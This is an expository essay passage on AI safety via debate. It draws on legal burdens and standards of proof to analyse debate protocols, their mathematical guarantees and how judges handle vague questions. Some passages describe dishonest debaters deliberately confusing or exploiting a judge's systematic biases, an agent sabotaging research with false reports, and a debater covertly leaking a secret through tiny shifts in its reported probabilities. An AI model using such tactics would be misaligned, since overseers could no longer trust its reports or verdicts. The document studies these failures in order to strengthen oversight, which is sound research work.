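The wording determined which side would lose if the judge remained in doubt, even though neither debater cheated and "safe" meant the same thing throughout. Courts face this problem in every trial, and argumentation theorists have borrowed much of their vocabulary for it from the law.

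### What lawyers mean by a burden of proof

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) starts from an example by the American evidence scholar Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If neither A nor B argues, M keeps the money and B wins. Wigmore calls A's predicament "the risk of nonpersuasion". B would still be unwise to stay silent, because B doesn't know whether even a weak argument from A would convince M.

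Lawyers call A's risk the burden of persuasion, and it stays with the same party throughout a trial. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point, and a party who brings none may lose before the jury considers the point. The tactical burden falls on whoever would lose if the argument stopped now. Walton and Macagno continue Wigmore's example to show how this burden moves. A reports that a town planner expects values in the area to rise. B replies that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits this, but says that many other experts agree. The tactical burden has passed from B to A and back to B, although A has had to persuade M all along.

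A burden of persuasion also needs a standard of proof. In American law, criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some civil cases require clear and convincing evidence. Most civil cases require only a preponderance of the evidence, which roughly means that one side's case is more convincing than the other's. The number of witnesses does not decide this. That is worth telling the judge of an AI debate, because a language model can produce as many supporting points as the word limit allows.

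Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, trace modern accounts of presumption to the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately. He held that a presumption in favour of a claim means the claim stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, whether or not the claim is probably true. For example, a court presumes a defendant innocent even if most of the people it tries are guilty.

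Godden and Walton add that defeating a presumption is easier than proving the opposite. Suppose the shop presumes that code is safe once it passes the standard tests, and Bob shows that the tests never included a late bank confirmation. This defeats the presumption, but it doesn't show that the code is unsafe. Alice now has to argue that the code is safe without relying on the presumption.

Some theorists doubt that these ideas belong outside the courtroom, but their objection has little force against AI debate. Walton and Macagno report that Hahn and Oaksford called the adoption of these ideas a "hasty transference" from law. A court has to reach a decision, whereas two friends arguing about history can each simply become slightly more or less confident. In AI debate, the judge also has to name a winner, and somebody may then have to decide whether to deploy the code.

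### Should the burden follow the claim or the costs?

The simplest rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. Godden and Walton quote it as "he who asserts must prove", and pragma-dialectics includes a version among its ten rules. It works well for the smaller claims within a debate. Without it, a debater could introduce premises as presumptions and leave the opponent to disprove them. Godden and Walton point out that an arguer would then get the benefits of asserting something with no more obligation than assuming it, so the best strategy would be to presume as much as possible. A debater trained by reward would probably learn that strategy quickly.

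The rule is much less helpful for the main question. Alice makes the claim if the shop asks whether the code is safe, but Bob makes it if the shop asks whether the code is unsafe. Whoever writes the question therefore assigns the burden of proof, perhaps without thinking about it.

Whately argued that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to change an existing institution. But he also noticed that a reformer who wants to abolish a restriction can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. Similarly, Bob can say that the old code should stay until Alice proves the new code safe. Alice can answer that the old code loses fifty good payments in every million, so Bob must justify keeping it. Whately relied on common sense to decide which presumption is stronger.

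An early critic, Alfred Sidgwick, thought rules about the burden of proof had no authority outside "certain artificial institutions". In ordinary argument, nobody is entitled to set them, and little happens to a person who puts the burden on the wrong side. AI debate is that kind of institution. Its designers can assign the burden as they like, and a debater who fails to meet it loses the reward.

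They still need a reason for assigning it one way rather than the other. According to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose account Godden and Walton also discuss, presumptions guide people who have to act before they know the facts, but the need to act doesn't determine what they should presume. That choice needs a separate justification, and the harm mistakes would cause is an obvious candidate. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, takes this approach in looking for an "optimal evidence threshold".

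The basic calculation is short. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A judge who accepts the claim makes a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is

(1 − *p*) × c(false acceptance).

A judge who rejects it makes a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is

*p* × c(false rejection).

Accepting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which happens when

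*p* > c(false acceptance) / [c(false acceptance) + c(false rejection)].

If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge should accept a claim only when its probability is above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above 0.5 is enough, which is close to the civil standard. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

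Real courts are less flexible than the formula. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the International Criminal Court uses the same standard of proof for war crimes as a local court uses for petty theft, although mistakes in the two kinds of case do very different amounts of harm.

The calculation also shows that the shop was wrong to use a standard of 0.75 for both "safe" and "unsafe". A standard of 0.75 for "safe" implies that approving dangerous code is three times as bad as holding back good code. Wrongly accepting "unsafe" holds back good code, and wrongly rejecting it lets dangerous code through. The second mistake is still three times as bad, so the standard for "unsafe" should be 1/4, or 0.25. The judge's 0.4 is above that, so the code is held back whichever question the shop asks. In general, the standards for a claim and its negation have to add up to 1.

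When the judge is 60% sure the code is safe, releasing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while holding it back has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. By asking "Is it unsafe?" and keeping the same standard, the shop chose to release the code, which had twice the expected loss.

So how bad each kind of error would be seems the better guide for the main question, and the assertion rule for the claims made along the way. But the formula requires someone to say how bad a double charge is compared with a lost sale, which may be hard. The judge's probabilities also have to be consistent. A judge who is 60% sure of "safe" after one debate may be 55% sure of "unsafe" after another, and no choice of standards will fix that. The formula also doesn't determine who should collect the evidence. If only Alice has the server logs, it makes sense to require them from her even when Bob has the burden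 of persuasion.

### Burdens hidden in the rules

People who design AI debates rarely discuss burdens of proof, but their rules assign them all the same.

Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each party defends a thesis, from a dissent, in which one party defends a thesis and the other only has to raise enough doubt about it. A debate between two assigned answers is a dispute. The judge must pick one answer, so the more convincing one wins. This is reasonable in an experiment where one of the two is always right. Outside such experiments, a judge might think that Alice's answer has a 30% chance of being right and Bob's a 20% chance, and that most likely both are wrong. If the judge must still pick one, Alice wins and gets the same reward as if she had proved her case.

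A forced choice also gives neither answer an official presumption. When the two cases seem equally good, some habit of the judge, such as preferring whoever spoke last, has to break the tie. That habit then works as a presumption that no designer chose.

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues drew up at OpenAI, if a debate ends early because neither side has challenged any objection, the judge is supposed to assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this assumption was wrong, because a debater's reasons for conceding may have little to do with whether the objection is sound.

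Suppose the honest debater expects to win 90% of the time if it concedes an objection. If it disputes the objection, the rest of the debate will be decided on that objection alone, and it expects to win 80% of the time. It therefore concedes, although the judge would have rejected the objection four times out of five. Similarly, a company may pay a small claim to avoid a trial, and the payment doesn't show that it was at fault. The decision to raise an objection is equally unreliable evidence that the objection is right. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success.

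Telling the judge to assume that one debater is honest creates another burden. If the judge catches Alice in a lie, Bob wins without having proved his answer. Barnes and colleagues defend the instruction by arguing that it only has to make honesty the best strategy. If honest debaters beat dishonest ones, well-trained debaters will be honest, and it doesn't matter how the judge handles a debate between two liars.

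Early in training, both debaters may make false claims in most debates. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who rewards only complete honesty may then not reliably favour the debater who lies less, so the models may have no way to become honest gradually.

### A proposer and a critic

Some protocols explicitly give the two sides different jobs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. Each then made two speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither side had to defend an assigned answer, and both could win if the critic agreed with the proposer.

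The main comparison was with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy, where the consultant is assigned an answer to defend. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so a critic could help only by checking the work better than the judge did, not by revealing hidden text.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Plain accuracy would have been misleading. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 42%.

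The table shows how that score changed when the researchers added a critic. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves, according to a review of transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
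| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three of the five judges a lot and made no significant difference to the other two. For the three that improved, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed about the same, so the critics did more than make the judges indiscriminately stricter. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, but it remained significant.

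Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances the more serious mistake, because rewarding a bad answer reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward. If they are right, the standard for accepting a solution should be above 0.5. But their scores don't show how well the judges would do at a standard of 0.9, since macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. False rejections may also do more harm than they suggest. If a model repeatedly gets no credit for correct solutions that are hard to explain, training will push it toward easier ones.

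The judges had presumptions of their own. When shown only a solution, the Qwen and Gemini judges that later benefited from a critic approved too many, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct ones. So even under identical rules, how much a proposer had to prove depended on the judge. A designer could measure this bias before any debate by showing the judge, without arguments, solutions already known to be right or wrong.

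The critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were a witness's testimony. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage can't explain why only some critics helped.

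Both conditions failed in the same two of only five pairs, so nobody can tell which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues also say they can't cleanly separate the gap between critic and judge from wider differences in ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems and described the dividing line as a minimum level of capability in the judge. That minimum can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and still benefited from a critic.

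Speeches after the opening statements made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This is a little surprising given argumentation theory. Godden and Walton describe Nicholas Rescher's idea that weighty evidence from one side creates a burden of further reply for the other, and that this burden can pass back and forth. Here it passed to the proposer once, and the proposer's reply hardly ever changed the verdict. Longer exchanges might still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't include.

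Critics can also reveal mistakes in the supposed ground truth. While running debates on another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that some automatic tests didn't match the written task. A critic who loses according to such a test may have been right.

### When nobody can find the error

As in the debate about the two water pipes, a critic may be sure that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-argument problem. A few mistakes can ruin a long argument even if almost every step is correct. If neither debater knows where the mistakes are, the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

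A dishonest debater can also say that a long, entirely correct argument probably contains an error somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether it is reliable enough to trust. Checking individual steps may not settle the disagreement, because almost every step in the flawed argument is correct too. If one step in a thousand is wrong and the judge has time to check twenty, the chance of finding the mistake is 2%.

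The two debaters are now arguing about who has the burden of proof. The proposer says that an argument should stand until somebody points out an error in it. The critic says that a proposer who wants the judge to rely on a thousand steps must show that all of them hold. The OpenAI rules put the burden on the critic, since they treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

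That rule resembles the argument from ignorance, which Richard Gaskins summed up as "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Walton and Macagno report his complaint that skilled advocates use this argument to exploit burdens of proof. They also report Ronald Allen's reply that the inference can be legitimate in court, where somebody has to decide with incomplete knowledge. In AI debate, whether the inference is legitimate depends largely on how likely the critic was to find an error if there was one.

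Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the critic never persuades the judge of a flaw that isn't there. If the critic would find a real flaw 90% of the time, its failure to find one raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to about 91%. If the critic would find a real flaw only 2% of the time, its failure raises the probability to only 50.5%. If the judge's standard is 75%, the critic's failure to find a flaw is enough to meet it only if the critic would find a real flaw at least two-thirds of the time.

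The honest debater can sometimes explain why a mistake would have been easy to spot, but Barnes and Christiano point out that this may not be possible. The debater may not know how easy the mistake would be to find, or may know only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

Giving the burden of proof to the proposer also has a drawback, because a strict judge would reject much of the knowledge that debate is supposed to make available. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many claims that they could not prove step by step to a layperson with 90% confidence. A physicist may recognise the right approach to a problem at once but need hundreds of steps to defend it. Even if the judge is 99.9% sure of each step, and the chances of error are independent, a thousand-step argument has only about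 a 37% chance of being entirely correct.

When an argument is too long to check, the shop can choose a default by considering which mistake would do more harm. If a change might charge customers twice, the burden of proof should probably be on Alice. But a default doesn't give the judge any more information, and it gives Bob a reason to make the debate as confusing as he can, because he wins if the judge can't decide. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and suggested that debaters may be able to justify only conclusions whose arguments are short, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Several later protocols are designed to guarantee more than this under stated mathematical assumptions.

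### A verdict of "not proven"

Scottish criminal courts long had a third verdict, "not proven", which acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did. AI debates could also allow a "not proven" verdict. The judge would then no longer have to reward Alice for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and developers could tell whether she had made a strong case or won by luck.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) describes debates in which the judge gives a degree of confidence. The judge may stay at 50–50 when one debater argued much better but left their case incomplete. Bowman accepts that many debates will go unresolved, as long as the judge is right about the ones that are resolved. Rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so if the judge is 75% confident in debater A, A gets a small reward and B a small penalty. At 50–50, neither gets anything.

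A verdict of "not proven" means the evidence was too weak, but the shop still has to decide whether the new code goes live, so it needs a default as much as before. At least it can now choose that default openly, knowing its downsides.

A more serious drawback of a third verdict is that, when used as a training signal, it can encourage a dishonest debater to confuse the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and "not proven" 0. A dishonest debater with a 20% chance of winning can expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If it can always confuse the judge into a verdict of "not proven", it gets 0 instead. The honest debater's expected reward then drops from 0.6 to 0, although it did nothing wrong. Barnes and colleagues listed forcing a draw among the dishonest strategies that worried them.

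Penalising both debaters for an unresolved debate might discourage stalling, but it would also punish an honest debater whose opponent stalls. It would give both of them a reason to push the judge towards a verdict, whether or not the evidence supports one. Counting "not proven" as a loss for the proposer puts the burden of proof back on the proposer and rewards critics for causing confusion.

Unresolved debates are also wasteful. If judges return "not proven" 60% of the time, developers need 250 debates to get 100 verdicts. The questions that do get resolved will tend to have short arguments that are easy to check. A model trained on them may get no training in honesty on the harder questions, where supervisors need it most.

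Debaters could also state their own uncertainty instead of leaving it all to the judge, but their reward must then depend on more than whose number looks better. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest probability is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The event happens in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases the exaggerated figure looks better, so a debater rewarded for winning will exaggerate.

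The proposed remedy is to score debaters by how much evidence each outcome provides for one over the other. One such rule uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to what happened. Over 100 cases, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points in each of 98 cases, roughly 2 in total, but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, or 10.6 in total. The honest debater therefore finishes more than 8 points ahead, despite losing 98 of the 100 cases.

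That calculation depends on something eventually happening or someone finding out the answer. A judge who is 50% sure that the code charges customers twice can order another test. A judge may also be 50% sure that "a man of 180 centimetres is tall" after measuring him and hearing all the debaters' arguments. If both verdicts are recorded as "not proven", a developer may send the second question back for more evidence, when it needs a cut-off for "tall".

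## Do the mathematical guarantees hold when the judge is unsure or the case is borderline?

Theorems about debate usually represent the judge as a function that always gives an answer, even when the judge is only half sure, for example, that a man of 180 centimetres is tall.

### The judge as a function

A debate theorem has the form "if the judge can answer small questions correctly, honest debaters win on large ones". The PSPACE result is the best-known example. The small questions come at the end of the debate, when the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to something like whether 7,919 is prime.

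A program can check whether a number is prime, but many small questions need a person to answer them. Theorists therefore add an oracle, a black box that answers any question it receives. In the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, the oracle stands for human judgement and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Their proofs define the correct answer to a small question as whatever the oracle returns, so the judge can't make a mistake at that level.

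Requiring the function to return 1 or 0 is harmless for primes, but nothing in the theorem determines which it returns when the question is whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner and colleagues define judges so that each one fixes exactly one set of correct answers. If one judge calls men tall from 178 centimetres and another from 183, a debater who argues that this man is tall counts as honest before the first judge and dishonest before the second.

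The more time a protocol saves the judge, the more the verdict depends on each answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much oversight is needed by the smallest number of bits of a transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. If one of those bits records whether a man of borderline height is tall, the whole verdict may depend on it.

None of these papers analyses vague words, so we have to infer the consequences for words like "tall" from the papers' definitions. Li and colleagues come closest, since they designed their protocol with "fuzzy human judgment" in mind.

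### A judge who says yes six times in ten

Some theorems allow the oracle to be random. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, introduces a protocol for debaters with realistic computing power. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

In the formal model with a random oracle, also called "debate with cross-examination", Alice states the probability of each next bit in a computation. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge consults the oracle repeatedly on that step and compares the results with Alice's stated probability.

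A random oracle suits borderline cases better. If 60% of people call the man tall, the oracle returns yes 60% of the time. But the theorem covers only computations that return yes more than two-thirds of the time when the true answer is yes, and less than one-third of the time when it is no. A computation that queries the oracle once about this man returns yes 60% of the time, which is between those thresholds, so the theorem does not cover it.

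A designer could ask 1,001 people and take the majority answer, which would almost always be yes. The theorem could then apply, but to the question of whether most people would call him tall, which has an answer even if "Is he tall?" doesn't.

The computation must also be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if no oracle probability changes by more than ε, the probability of a final yes changes by at most *K* × ε. The judge's work grows with the square of *K*. With the constants that Holland, Zhu and Xue give in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million oracle answers even when *K* is 1. That is too many to collect from people, although constants in proofs are often much larger than practice requires.

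### Why tiny changes in probability matter

Doubly-efficient debate still requires that Alice can carry out the whole computation, which is often infeasible. It also doesn't solve the obfuscated-argument problem for the broader class of questions that debaters must break down recursively. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses that problem by giving the two debaters different roles.

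Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If Bob can't find the flaw in a thousand-step argument, he can lower his estimate for every step a little. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't show which estimate is wrong.

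Unfortunately, Bob can do the same to a sound argument. As an illustration, suppose a conclusion needs all of 20 independent sub-claims, each stating that one part of a system is "adequately tested". If Bob gives each a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If Alice is right that each deserves 0.97, it has a probability of

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

A judge who accepts conclusions above 0.5 rejects the first and accepts the second. The difference may come entirely from two more people in every hundred applying "adequately" generously enough to say yes. Alice would need about 500 people's answers on a single sub-claim to clearly distinguish a gap of two percentage points from chance.

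(The independence is doubtful as well. All 20 sub-claims contain the same vague word, and a strict reader may reject several at once. If everyone who accepted one sub-claim accepted them all, the conclusion would be as probable as any one of them, 0.95 or 0.97.)

Prover-estimator debate has a guarantee only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. An honest debater can win such arguments with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent.

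Li and colleagues describe two further limits of the guarantee. First, it holds on average over a range of questions, so trained debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Borderline questions could easily make up much of that fraction, though nobody has shown that they do. Second, the guarantee relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy Alice chooses, but training has to find that reply, which may depend on her strategy in a complicated way.

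### How many errors would reverse the conclusion?

Li and colleagues' own protocol covers the same class of stable arguments but gives stronger guarantees. In their social-science example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even without knowing which ones she is wrong about, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim.

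If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to reverse the conclusion, so Bob would have to check all 50.

The measure behind this is fractional block sensitivity. A set of Alice's sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing her answers to all of them reverses the conclusion. Each sub-claim is given a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. Li and colleagues report that a limit on it is equivalent to the stability that prover-estimator debate needs.

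| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of hitting a false sub-claim, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 56 of 99 papers support the claim | 7 | 8 | 12.5% |
| All 20 sub-claims hold, and the conclusion needs them all | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The debate runs as follows:

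1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must add up to the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds a limit ρ that the designers set beforehand, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After *d* rounds, the judge answers the one small question that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

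This works because, if Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing one of them. Over *d* rounds, the probability that a falsehood reaches the judge is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions catch a false claim 95% of the time. By comparison, checking everything would take nearly a million questions if there were 99 sub-claims at every level.

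Honesty is a dominant strategy here. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does, and Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does. The guarantee also holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They doubt that any protocol could avoid doing so, because that would require reading the code of a human judgement.

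They suggest distrusting any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them changes. This is sensible, and it implies that some questions containing vague words still have clear answers. Suppose the question is whether most of the 99 men in a choir are tall, when 56 clearly are, 33 clearly aren't, and ten are around 180 centimetres. The answer is yes however we classify those ten, because 56 is already a majority.

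Alice still has to be careful about which men she names. Suppose she lists all 66, and the judge says no to a borderline man half the time. Bob picks one of the ten borderline men in 15% of debates, so Alice loses about 8% of debates even though her conclusion is right. Over 20 repetitions, she has a 79% chance of losing at least once. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because their oracle always gives the same answer and Alice can consult it beforehand. With a real judge, she would do better to name only the 56 clear cases. The judge then never has to rule on a borderline man, but needs more debates to trust her argument, because its sensitivity rises from 3.9 to 8.

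Now suppose only 45 of the men are clearly tall and ten are borderline. Whether most of the men are tall depends on where the line is. If Alice names all 55, six errors would reverse her conclusion and the sensitivity is about 9. This is within a limit of 10, even though moving the cut-off slightly could reclassify all ten borderline men. The stability check counts how many answers would have to change, but doesn't account for how likely they are to change or whether one shift in the meaning of "tall" would change them together.

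### What a safety case would have to assume

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations set out what a developer would need to prove before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and argues that it has become honest enough for the job. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

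Their sketch assumes a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. They have prover-estimator debate in mind, so the sketch also needs stability. They regard a lack of stability as a practical problem more than a danger, because the protocol returns no answer, rather than a false one, when a question is unstable. But the protocol wouldn't be much use if it returned no answer to a large share of the questions that matter.

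Li and colleagues' protocol is stricter, since Alice loses if her argument is unstable. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true, but an honest Alice can't win with that argument. In legal terms, she has the burden of proving that the claim is true by some margin. That may be reasonable, but a developer who takes her loss as a sign that the claim is false will be wrong.

The safety case also needs "good human input", meaning that people, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they get. This requirement is hard even to state for a borderline question, since there may be no correct answer to reward.

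Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements and limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to be less systematically biased. Vague questions are harder to exclude. One of their sample tasks is to "determine what decision rule or structure is appropriate" for storing context in a piece of software. "Appropriate" may have a precise meaning once somebody specifies a speed and a budget. Until then, two competent engineers can agree about every measurement and still disagree about which structure is appropriate.

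### Errors that a debater can aim for

Random errors are manageable because the question can be asked again. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a debater can learn what they are. Suppose a judge answers 99% of small questions correctly but always overestimates the height of men in long coats. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice chooses the sub-claims. If all her false ones overstate the height of men in long coats, the judge will accept whichever one Bob picks, and repeating the debate won't help. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it counts whatever the judge answers as correct.

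Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. Carro and colleagues summarise their 2026 analysis of recursive debates as showing that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. Good average accuracy gives little protection, because a debater can steer the debate towards the questions the judge handles worst. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people make such errors. In that study, changes to how one side argued moved the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by 8.6 percentage points.

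Lechner and colleagues prove that even a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes in training. They describe learning problems in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, every learner's mistakes grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the labels are correct except in *k* rounds, a learner can keep its total mistakes only a little above *k* over a long run. These are worst cases, but inconsistent rulings on a vague word could have the same effect, since no single cut-off would fit them all.

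In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a rule under which Alice wins only if her argument would still hold if a small fraction ε of the human answers were wrong. The AI researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. Where there is no ground truth for the human answers, nobody can count how many are wrong. This objection is especially strong for vague words, because if people split 60 to 40 on whether a man is tall, the error rate could be put at 40%, 60% or zero.

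A jury is another possible defence. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that juries help when the jurors' errors are mostly uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias that the jurors share. For example, if eleven jurors judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If a debater has found a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%.

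Adding jurors does little once their errors are correlated. By a standard approximation that appears in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, *n* jurors whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eleven jurors are worth fewer than three, and even a thousand are worth fewer than three and a half. Copies of one AI model would probably have a higher correlation than that. Carro and colleagues saw signs of the problem in their own experiments with panels of identical AI judges, where majority voting preserved the error that most of them shared.

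On a borderline question, jurors may disagree without any of them being wrong. A large jury would then make the verdict more repeatable, because it would reliably report the majority opinion. Designers should be clear that they are measuring majority opinion, since a repeatable verdict can easily be mistaken for a correct one.

### True evidence, chosen for effect

All these theorems are about whether the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, examines what else the judge comes to believe during the debate. Suppose a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants the judge to think that the owner neglected its maintenance, which is not the question. Several true pieces of evidence would establish the danger, so the debater picks the ones that also hint at neglect. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but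 the judge may also come to believe that the owner was negligent.

Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's official goal, such as winning, from a hidden goal that it can pursue without losing. In their analysis of doubly-efficient debate, Alice's hidden goal is to reveal a secret. She reports each probability honestly except for a tiny shift, up or down, that depends on the secret. If the shift is less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150 times *K*, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to stop her, and her chance of winning hardly changes. Over *T* steps, the information she conveys grows at least in proportion to *T* times the square of the shift, until she has revealed the whole secret.

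With *K* at 1, the shift has to stay below about 0.0004, so this kind of signalling would take millions of steps to convey much and poses little danger to a person reading six short speeches. The bridge example is more realistic because choosing a whole piece of evidence is a much larger move than shifting a probability in the fourth decimal place, but the theorem doesn't directly cover that example.

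Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets Bob complain if Alice's last *W* reports lean in the same direction on average, even if no single report is far enough off to dispute. A window of 10,000 steps makes him about 100 times as sensitive to a steady lean, but gives the judge more work.

Holland and colleagues don't discuss vague words, but selective evidence is likely to have more influence when a question contains one. The judge of the bridge debate could reach the right verdict despite the hints about maintenance, because the verdict didn't depend on whether the owner had neglected the bridge. In a borderline case, the choice of true evidence can affect the verdict, as when one debater mentions only jockeys and the other only basketball players. Bob's new complaint wouldn't help, because it depends on comparing Alice's numbers with the oracle's, and no oracle can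 provide the number of jockeys a fair debater would have mentioned.

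## Do debates lead human judges to the truth on disputed facts?

Theorems about debate start from an assumption about how well the judge answers small questions. Experiments can measure how well real judges do, if the researchers know the right answers and hide them from the judges.

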